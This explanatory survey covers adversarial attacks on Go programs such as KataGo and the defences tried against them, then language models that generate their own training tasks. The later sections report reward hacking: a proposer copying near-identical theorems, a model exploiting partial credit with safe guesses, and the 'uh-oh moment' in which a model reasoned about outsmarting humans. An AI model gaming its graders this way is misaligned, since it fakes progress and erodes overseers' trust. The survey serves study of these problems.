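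Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that the choice of opponent is the underlying cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself, equally strong and judging positions the same way, may have little reason to explore and could settle on a method of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. This connects the game theory with Wu's account, because more varied opponents might have attacked the rings and supplied the missing examples.

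Adding examples by hand helped, which supports the idea that the data were too sparse. When KataGo's developers started just 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions with looping groups, the original adversary's win rate fell steadily. Wang and colleagues compared three network designs during this period, with 18, 40 and 60 blocks of layers. All three improved about equally for a given amount of data, so the supply of examples seems to have mattered more than the size of the network. But all three were *convolutional networks*, and many people suspected that this type of network was the problem.

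### Would a different type of network have avoided the problem?

In a convolutional network, each layer updates every point on the board using only nearby points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. KataGo also summarises the whole board within some layers, but most of its network's computation is still local. Such a network could plausibly follow a chain of stones step by step without detecting that the chain forms a loop. Every program known to have the weakness probably used a convolutional network, although two of them are closed-source.

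Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network in which a single layer can combine information from any parts of the board. Their training method was similar to KataGo's. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have learned the mistake from a convolutional network.

Their strongest version had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. It played about as well as the best human players at 32,768 visits per move. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, it also won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits.

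| Opponent of the transformer program | Transformer's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary, no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Cyclic adversary after further training against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2.5 percent matters because the original adversary loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, so it could hardly have won those games by playing good Go. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer when it was playing with 65,536 visits. The transformer even misjudged looping groups on boards as small as 11×11, where information has less distance to travel.

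The experiment shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem. Longer training might also have helped, since their program used only about 4 percent as much training compute as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

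The experiment does not rule out that the type of network matters. The two programs differ in strength and training, and each faced an adversary adapted to it, so their win rates cannot show which design is more vulnerable. A convolutional network could still make loops harder to learn, even if other kinds of network also get them wrong.

One of the professional games provides separate evidence about missing data. Ryan Li beat the transformer after it fell behind in the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with that weakness by adding many of the opening's variations to the training data by hand, but the transformer's training data had no such additions. The transformer won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the opening. These are only two games, but the opening seems to have been difficult for self-play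 with either type of network.

### What happens inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The best moves and the safety of every group stay the same, and the score changes by at most one point. A good player would judge the two positions almost identically, but many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently.

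This is strong evidence that the loop itself causes the mistake. If the cause were only a crowded board or a large group with few liberties, breaking the loop with one stone should make little difference.

The researchers then compared the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) for the two positions. Each layer produces 256 *channels*, which are 19×19 grids with one number per point on the board. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

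The researchers also gave the same position to the original KataGo and to a version that had trained on looping groups. The two networks differed in much the same channels that changed when the ring was broken. As a check, they made a one-stone change to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual. When the ring was actually safe, the difference was still visible but fainter.

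The error may begin before these channels. The retrained networks began to diverge from the original around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. They examined only four pairs of positions, and they did not alter the channels directly to see whether KataGo would then defend its rings, which would have tested cause and effect better.

The activations are consistent with Wu's view that the network applies a faulty rule to loops. They cannot show why it learned that rule, since either a lack of examples or an unsuitable network could produce the same activations.

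### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The remaining explanations are compatible. KataGo played only against itself, so it never faced an opponent that attacked rings, and its games contained few useful examples of them. The network instead applied a rule to rings that worked for ordinary groups. A better network might have generalised correctly from those few examples, and better opponents might have supplied more. Rings are also not KataGo's only weakness, because a later adversary found a trick that does not involve them.

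An experiment without self-play could test whether the weakness comes from too few examples or from a limitation of the network. Researchers could generate many capturing races with looping groups, each small enough for a computer to solve exactly. They could then train convolutional networks and transformers on data in which loops make up 0.01, 1 or 10 percent of the positions, and test them on loop sizes and shapes left out of training. If errors on the new loops disappear as loops become more common in the training data, the original problem was mainly a lack of data. If a network learns the loops it has seen but keeps failing on new ones, it has not learned the general idea, and adding examples will fix the problem only slowly.

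A second experiment would test the choice of opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest two alternatives to ordinary self-play that might discover the cyclic attack on their own. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) keeps a population of players and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the others. DeepNash, which DeepMind developed for the board game Stratego, uses a learning rule designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Researchers could train two copies of the same network, one with ordinary self-play and the other with one of these methods, using equal compute and no hand-made loops. They could then train a new adversary against each program.

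If the choice of opponent is the main cause, the alternative method should produce attacks on rings during training, and the program it trains should be much harder to beat. If rings come under attack often and the program still misjudges them, the cause is more likely to be how the network generalises. Researchers could run this experiment with less compute than KataGo's training took by starting on 11×11 boards, where the transformer also made its mistakes.

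## Attempts to remove the weaknesses by further training

Once Wang and colleagues had shown which positions KataGo misjudged, its developers could add them to the training data. From December 2022 they started 0.08 percent of self-play games, or one in 1,250, from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Online players then found other arrangements of looping groups that caused trouble, and the developers added these too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Neither side begins the long attack on a ring in ordinary self-play, but games started from these positions have the attack already under way, so the capture is close enough for the search to find.

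Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo never lost to the original adversary after this training, which was meant to defend against it. But that adversary had learned to beat an older network. When Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on seeded positions. They judged the defences by three standards. KataGo should not make losing mistakes that a human would avoid, an adversary should need a lot of compute to learn to beat it, and extra search should let KataGo overcome any remaining weakness.

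### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses other than rings, Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. They trained it against the December 2023 network, using 6 percent of the compute that had gone into training that network. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo made 512 visits per move, and they estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64. It won by getting KataGo to give up two stones without gaining anything in return.

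The trick depends on the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position. Suppose KataGo plays White and has a single stone inside a black group that should die. White adds a second stone next to the first, leaving the pair with one liberty, and Black fills it to capture both. Black's capturing stone now has only one liberty, and White could normally capture it by playing where the first white stone stood. But that would recreate the position from before White added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. Black uses the next turn to make a second eye, and the group lives.

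White can escape only by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. The extra stones change the board, so the capture no longer repeats an earlier position.

The outcome can even depend on which version of superko the players use. *Positional* superko forbids any repeated arrangement of stones, while *situational* superko forbids a repeat only when the same player is to move as before. In this sequence, White was to move when the arrangement first appeared and Black would be to move when it recurred, so only positional superko blocks the capture.

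The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. At move 206 it first offered the adversary two stones, which did no harm, and it kept making similar offers. After the adversary formed an eye at move 263, another offer at that spot would save a large adversary group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

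KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko currently forbids. That input cannot help when KataGo makes the gift, because the forbidden capture is still two moves away. The gift would not have gained KataGo anything under any other rule either.

David Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Which version of the superko rule is used almost never affects who is winning. Shapes like the one in the gift attack come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, which makes them harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the dangerous positions, the network's predictions did not change. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and extended this to the rare case where it is not.

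The missing examples are harder to notice than missing rings, because a developer who counted how often the shape occurred in the training data would conclude that KataGo had seen plenty of it.

Search corrects this mistake much more easily, because the disaster is only two or three moves away. The attack became far less effective as KataGo's visits increased. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, reproduced it by hand at one visit per move but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

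### Larger rings

Tseng and colleagues also continued training the cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network. With a small change to its strategy, the adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The extra training took 8 percent as much compute as the defence.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary again, and it won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary led KataGo to build a longer and larger ring. It also connected some of its own surrounding stones, which gave them more liberties. This may have made the attack harder to detect, since KataGo would have to look further ahead to find the danger while it could still escape.

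Pelrine managed to repeat both cyclic attacks against the December 2023 network. The attack with the smaller ring worked at 512 visits only after more than 20 failed attempts. KataGo kept responding to the threat in time, so Pelrine made the decisive move threaten other stones too. KataGo gave up those stones and still had one chance to save the ring, but played elsewhere. The attack with the larger ring was easier for a human to use. Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits after two failures, although the network had not yet trained on that version of the attack.

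### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers kept the seeded share small because they mainly want a program that plays ordinary games well. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some ordinary strength and tried a more thorough defence called *iterated adversarial training*. The defender started as the network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and the attacker started as the original cyclic adversary.

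In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the new defender until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its compute limit. Training against the attacker takes more games than training from chosen positions, but it doesn't require someone who knows enough about Go to write the positions.

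At 256 visits, the defender quickly learned in every round to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it was training against. It rarely reached 100 percent, a poor result against an opponent that loses to amateurs. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers, so training did not cycle as it would in rock-paper-scissors. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the defender's training data, which still included games from every previous round.

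The ninth attacker nevertheless won 42 percent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, and up to 90 percent when the defender searched less. Training it took 26 percent of the compute used to train the defender. It too attacked a ring, this time around a very small inner group. A human would defend against all nine versions in much the same way, but what the defender learned from one version did not carry over reliably to the next.

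The ninth attacker beat the defenders that the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had trained against, even when those defenders used a lot of search. These defenders had looked more robust in the earlier rounds because the attackers trained against them did fairly badly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those weaker attackers had got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works, because a better attacker may succeed.

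They also tested the final defender against a new adversary, trained from the early one that had not learned to attack rings and without access to any of the intermediate defenders. It still found a cyclic attack, which the researchers call the *atari attack* because the attacker leaves many stones in *atari*, the Go term for having one liberty left. The adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, and its training used less than 5 percent as much compute as the defender's. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and by then its training had stopped making progress. Another new adversary also failed when the defender searched deeply.

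The table compares these attacks with the original one.

| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Original cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
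| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% |

The attackers differ from one defence to the next, so small differences between the defences mean little. But extra search protected the defended versions much better than it protected the undefended program. The undefended KataGo lost 82 percent of its games at a million visits, while the defended versions lost between 27 and 56 percent with about a fifteenth as much search.

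The defence helped much less at low levels of search. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari attacker was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits, which is less training than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended KataGo. The defended programs still failed the human standard, since they lost rings that a novice could have saved.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The 26 percent figure instead compares the ninth attacker with all the training that went into the final defender, including KataGo's original training. Because finding new attacks took far more compute than fixing known ones, Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. They also suggest looking for training methods that generalise better from a few examples.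 Another possibility is to let the defender keep learning while it is in use, since all of these attacks relied on a frozen target.

### How much KataGo has improved

In an interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions with looping groups that it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many special cases and nobody knows how to make a network handle all of them reliably.

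In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some ways that fights around a ring can differ. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture a group outside it, and each group can have a different number of liberties. An attacker needs to find only one combination that KataGo misjudges, and once it wins that way, it has little reason to look for others.

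If there were ten such features with three possibilities each, they would make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. KataGo's training website recorded about 408,000 new self-play games in one week of 2026. If 0.3 percent of these, or about 1,200, began from seeded positions, it would take roughly 48 weeks to play one game for each combination. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. Wu thinks that too little of what the network learns from these races carries over to rings.

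Training on chosen positions can work very well when the target is narrow. Wu tried it on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection of Go problems from the early 1700s, in which a string of more than a dozen stones has one liberty left but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the wider fight. After its normal training, KataGo was almost hopeless at the problem because such positions are so rare. Wu then trained a version on games that all started from this position. It was finding new moves after about half a week, and volunteers who continued the work for months changed the accepted view of who wins and by how much.

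Fixing a wider range of weaknesses was harder. Wu spent a few months training a network only for 9×9 boards, using many positions that KataGo had misjudged at that size as part of the training. The network became much better, but it still gives questionable evaluations in many side variations.

KataGo has also started using transformer networks. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the developers added them to the main training run on 25 August. The strongest network on the site is now a transformer. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance.

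Nobody seems to have published a test in which they trained a new adversary against these networks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built lost to a cyclic attack, so the change of design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness. KataGo's ratings do not show whether the weakness remains, because they come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit another.

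*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al.) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet plays better Go than a purely convolutional network, and it cut an existing adversary's success rate from about 70 to 24 percent. The paper describes it as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo's seeded training also did well against an existing adversary, but failed after the adversary trained against it.

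### Training against a population

All these defences kept ordinary self-play and added something to it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead makes the search for exploits the main part of training. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides the method into three repeated phases, starting from a population of random policies:

1. *Complete*: every policy in the population plays every other, which fills in a table of results.
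2. *Solve*: the algorithm uses the table to compute a mixture of policies, usually a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players may choose only from the population.
3. *Expand*: a new policy trains to beat that mixture and joins the population.

The third phase can use ordinary reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the algorithm draws an opponent at random from the mixture for each game.

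Suppose a population in rock-paper-scissors starts with a player who always chooses rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this small game is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time. No new policy can beat this mixture, so its exploitability is zero. A player trained only against the latest version, scissors, would have gone back to rock.

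The same calculation shows what PSRO might do for Go with a population of three players: KataGo, the original cyclic adversary and a human amateur. The assumptions are, as before, that KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3 percent of the time. The equilibrium mixture is then about 34 percent KataGo, 34 percent adversary and 32 percent amateur. A new program trained against this mixture would meet the cyclic attack in about a third of its games. An algorithm that selected opponents by general strength would have discarded the adversary, because it is a very weak player by ordinary standards.

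PSRO's guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, which include Go, but they assume that the algorithm can find a best response whenever one exists. If the new policy gets stuck, as three of the nine attackers in the KataGo experiment did, the population may seem unbeatable when it is not.

Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler kind of population training in two small simulated games. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few kinds of adversary, so they trained each victim against a population of opponents. New adversaries then needed more training to exploit the victims, and larger populations gave better protection. These results support the idea that variety matters, but the defence only delayed the attacks, and the games were far simpler than Go.

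### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a population on a much larger scale in 2019. It first learned from records of human games, then trained in a *league* of current and past agents with different roles. The *main agents* trained to beat every agent in the league, and played more often against opponents that were hard for them to beat. *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the current main agents, while *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, and DeepMind reset them from time to time so that they would search for new weaknesses.

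AlphaStar's training resembles the iterated training of KataGo, but several exploiters worked in parallel and the main agents kept playing old opponents. The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players on the official game server. This ranking measures average strength against people who mostly didn't know how the program tended to play.

An earlier version of AlphaStar shows that such results can be misleading. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals by a combined 10–0. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then played a live game against a newly trained version that had to move its view around the map as a human does. Komincz repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army back, which gave Komincz time to build a winning force. DeepMind developed the exploiter roles of the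 final league after this match. The final agents' ranking does not show how they would do against an adversary trained for a million games against a frozen copy, as the KataGo adversary was.

### Learning rules that aim for an equilibrium

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, plays only against itself but changes what it learns from each game. In Stratego the players hide the identity of their pieces, so a good player has to bluff and vary its play. Ordinary self-play can chase its own tail in such a game. DeepNash prevents this by adjusting the reward. In a simplified form, a player who chooses action a while the opponent chooses b receives

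r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(μ(b) / μ_ref(b))

Here r is the ordinary reward, π and μ are the two players' current policies, π_ref and μ_ref are fixed reference policies, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action much more often than the reference policy would, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. If η = 0.2 and a player chooses rock 60 percent of the time while the reference policy chooses it a third of the time, the penalty for playing rock is 0.2 × log(1.8), or about 0.12.

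The penalty makes the two policies converge instead of cycling. Once they converge, DeepNash makes them the new references and starts again. In theory, repeating this leads to a Nash equilibrium, but a neural network can only approximate the process.

DeepNash won 84 percent of 50 ranked online Stratego matches against expert human players in 2022. This win rate is another measure of average strength. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. That makes it impossible to calculate DeepNash's exploitability exactly.

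*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests the same learning rule more directly in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The researchers froze their agent, Solly, at several points in its training and trained opponents to beat it, with a separate opponent for each seat. In a small three-player version, the opponent's average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions of Solly. Solly had therefore become harder to exploit, though a better opponent might win more. The figure may also partly reflect differences between seats, since some may be worth more than others even under perfect play.

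*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the method behind the strongest results in poker, has produced strategies that are much harder to exploit. The algorithm plays both sides and records a *regret* for every action at every decision. The regret is how much better the player would have done by always choosing that action there. The algorithm then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 3 for betting, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it bets 75 percent of the time, calls 25 percent of the time and never folds. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

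CFR considers every decision in the game, including those that good players would rarely reach, so it doesn't depend on self-play to visit them. *Approximate Exploitability* reports that CFR+, an improved version of CFR, has an exploitability of about 0.00001 after 1,000 iterations in Leduc poker, a tiny form of the game. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used CFR+ on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game people play. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand from their program Cepheus, which is under one cent when the big blind is $10.

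No-limit poker is too large for this, because players can bet any amount. Programs have had to group similar situations, solve the simplified game and use the solution in the real one. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading no-limit programs with *local best response*, a simple attack that looks only a short way ahead. The programs lost more per hand than they would have by folding every time. They were strong against other programs, but their simplified games had left large gaps. Libratus reduced this problem by solving the later part of each hand in more detail during play. It beat professionals who could study its hands every evening, which is better evidence than a win over unprepared opponents, though much weaker than a calculated bound.

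In 2025 another group combined self-play with search during the game to play Stratego far better than the best humans. Training cost a few thousand dollars, so superhuman play in a game of bluffing no longer requires an industrial budget. But KataGo was also superhuman, and its results against strong humans did not reveal its vulnerability to the cyclic attack.

### Whether these methods would help in Go

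Tseng and colleagues did not try PSRO or DeepNash's method on Go themselves. Nobody seems to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against a full-strength Go program trained with either method, or with a league or CFR.

The methods would probably not help equally. DeepNash and CFR are especially useful in games with hidden information, where a player has to randomise well. Go does not require this. A Go program trained with DeepNash's rule would still learn mainly from positions from its own play, so attacks on rings might remain rare in its training data. CFR avoids that problem by considering every decision, but this is impossible in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

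PSRO and AlphaStar's exploiters address the gap more directly, because they reward a player for finding any plan that beats the current program, even if it works badly against other opponents. The main obstacle is the amount of compute this takes. Training seven adversaries like the one that beat KataGo at high levels of search would use about as much compute as KataGo's entire training, and after nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues were still finding new versions of the same attack.

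## Language models that generate their own training tasks

In Go, the opponent makes the game difficult and the rules determine who has won. A language model that practises mathematics has neither, so researchers have to supply replacements. Most systems use a *proposer*, which sets tasks, a *solver*, which attempts them, and a grader, which marks the answers. The proposer and solver are often the same model given different instructions, much as a Go program plays both colours.

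If the proposer gained whatever the solver lost, it would do best by setting impossible tasks. Designers therefore reward it for tasks that the solver can sometimes complete. Unlike chess or Go, the resulting game is not zero-sum, so the theorems about self-play in two-player zero-sum games do not apply to it.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on short Python programs that the models wrote themselves. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them from the others. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1:

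- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input 3, and predicts the output, 7.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output 7, and looks for an input that produces it.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

The first example was a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt contained a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Python ran each new program and recorded its output, so the model did not have to supply the answer to its own question. The system discarded programs that crashed, used restricted software packages or gave different outputs on two runs. The last check can miss random programs, since one that simulates a coin flip gives the same result twice half the time.

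Python also checked the solver's answers. In abduction, any input that produces the right output is correct. In induction, the solver's program has to work on examples the solver has not seen, so listing the visible answers is not enough. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −0.5, and an answer in an unreadable format −1.

The proposer's reward for a task is 1 minus the solver's success rate over several attempts, so a task the solver always solves earns 0. A task the solver never solves also earns 0, by a special exception. Without that exception, impossible tasks would earn the highest reward.

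Other systems pay most for tasks that the solver gets right half of the time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common one. Yu, Chen and Tan (2026), in *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit*, use the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the true success rate. Leaving out penalties for repetition, the rewards are:

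| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver has managed at least once, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875. Luck can produce this result, since a task with a true success rate of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

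Yu and colleagues prove that a success rate of one half gives the strongest training signal in their method. Their solver learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing about success when all the attempts succeed or all fail. If the success rate is p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99 percent at p = 0.5 and still 83 percent at p = 0.2, so excluding tasks that the solver almost always or almost never completes matters much more than choosing tasks with a success rate of exactly one half.

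Zhao and colleagues' best-known result came from a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for code. Its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written tasks. The combined gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. "Zero data" refers only to the practice tasks, since the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

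Training the proposer contributed little to this improvement. In another 7-billion-parameter model, training only the solver gave a combined average of 45.4, against 46.8 when both roles were trained. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison on the code model, with three runs of the full method and one of solver-only training. The mathematics score rose from 40.5 to 47.7 with both roles trained and to 48.0 with only the solver trained. The coding score rose from 46.6 to 56.9 with both and to 55.0 with only the solver. Most of the improvement seems to come from practising on tasks with reliable answers, whether or not the proposer is trained.

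Zhao and colleagues also flagged a worrying output, which they call the "uh-oh moment". A model trained from Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, but the reward depended on the final answer and the format, so nothing in training discouraged the model from reasoning this way.

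### Programs and proof checkers as graders

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, learned from proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model first translated about a million human-written problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and trained on those that Lean verified. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, because AlphaProof could learn from a correct proof even if the statement didn't match the original problem.

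At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. During that time it generated variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of them, which gave it more examples similar to the problem it was trying to solve. AlphaProof used more human material than AlphaZero, since most of its training statements derived from problems people had written.

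In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a whole interactive environment as a program, including the code that checks whether the solver has succeeded. It also writes a hint, and its reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the score without it. If the solver scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.4 alone, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible or trivial, because the hint does not change the score.

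At 30 billion parameters, a model trained with this method scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best baseline with a fixed set of environments. The grader is less independent than Lean because the model being trained wrote the scoring code. Python executes that code exactly, but the code may reward the wrong thing.

Similarly, a problem described in words may not match its formal version. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn practical problems, such as scheduling, into equations. The proposer writes each problem both in words and as equations, which commercial optimisation software then solves. The solver sees only the words, so if the two versions differ, it is penalised for reading the words correctly. Even so, the model matched leading systems trained on annotated examples.

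An exact grader also does not measure whether a task is worth doing. *CompassPlay* rewarded a Lean proposer for theorems whose proofs would train the solver in much the same direction as the proof of a theorem the solver had already proved. The proposer had that earlier theorem in its input, and after 75 rounds, 96 percent of its eligible proposals were near-copies of such theorems, many with only the variables renamed. Lean correctly accepted the proofs, but they taught the solver almost nothing new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

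Models can also exploit partial credit. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model practised predicting physical events and received higher rewards for answers closer to the truth. On one kind of task, its reward averaged 0.373 over 100 rounds, although it never gave an exact answer. On other tasks, it repeatedly answered that objects had started at rest, or chose the middle value from a list, because such guesses are rarely very far off.

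### Documents, votes and model judges

Program execution works only for tasks that someone can express as a program. SPICE instead gives the proposer a passage from a large collection of documents and has it write a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Access to the passage lets the proposer write questions about things the model has not learned, but the answer taken from the passage is only as reliable as the document and the proposer's reading of it.

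R-Zero has no outside source of answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The system keeps questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, a method that adds a small number of human-written examples to this loop.

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, with the same two starting models. The paper's own method, DiagEvo, also uses votes, but it adds a second language model that analyzes the solver's failures and selects which kinds of mistake the proposer should target.

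| Method | Source of correct answers | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Program execution | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| R-Few | Majority vote and human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| DiagEvo | Majority vote | 53.5 | 57.4 |

Absolute Zero has the most reliable grader but the smallest gains, probably because it trained only on code, whereas most of the other methods trained on questions closer to the benchmarks. A perfect grader does not help with kinds of task that never occur in training. Small differences in the table mean little, because Wei and colleagues took the results for Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Few from another paper rather than rerunning the experiments.

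Majority voting becomes less reliable as training continues. Suppose each question has one tempting wrong answer and the solver answers 11 times. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the vote will be right about 75 percent of the time. If the chance is only 40 percent, the vote will be right about 25 percent of the time. The proposer is rewarded most when the answers are evenly split, so training leads it towards the questions on which the vote is least reliable. The answers may also be split because the question makes no sense.

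*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79 to 63 percent during training. In Huang and colleagues' own tests of R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

Many tasks have no single correct answer. For these, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that scores the solver's responses and learns alongside the solver and proposer. Learning from its own scores would reinforce the judge's biases, so it learns from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how it was produced. One pair compares the solver's answer with an answer from the proposer, which has not been trained to answer questions. The other compares an answer assembled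 from easier subtasks with one written in a single attempt.

On models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than its baselines on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It was still improving after ten rounds, while the baselines, R-Zero and G-Zero, got worse after two. But J-Zero's judge started as an existing model trained to score responses, so J-Zero began with outside information about what people prefer.

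G-Zero does without a separate judge. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and the model answers with and without the hint. The proposer's reward is how much less probable the unaided answer becomes once the model sees the hint:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question, hint)]

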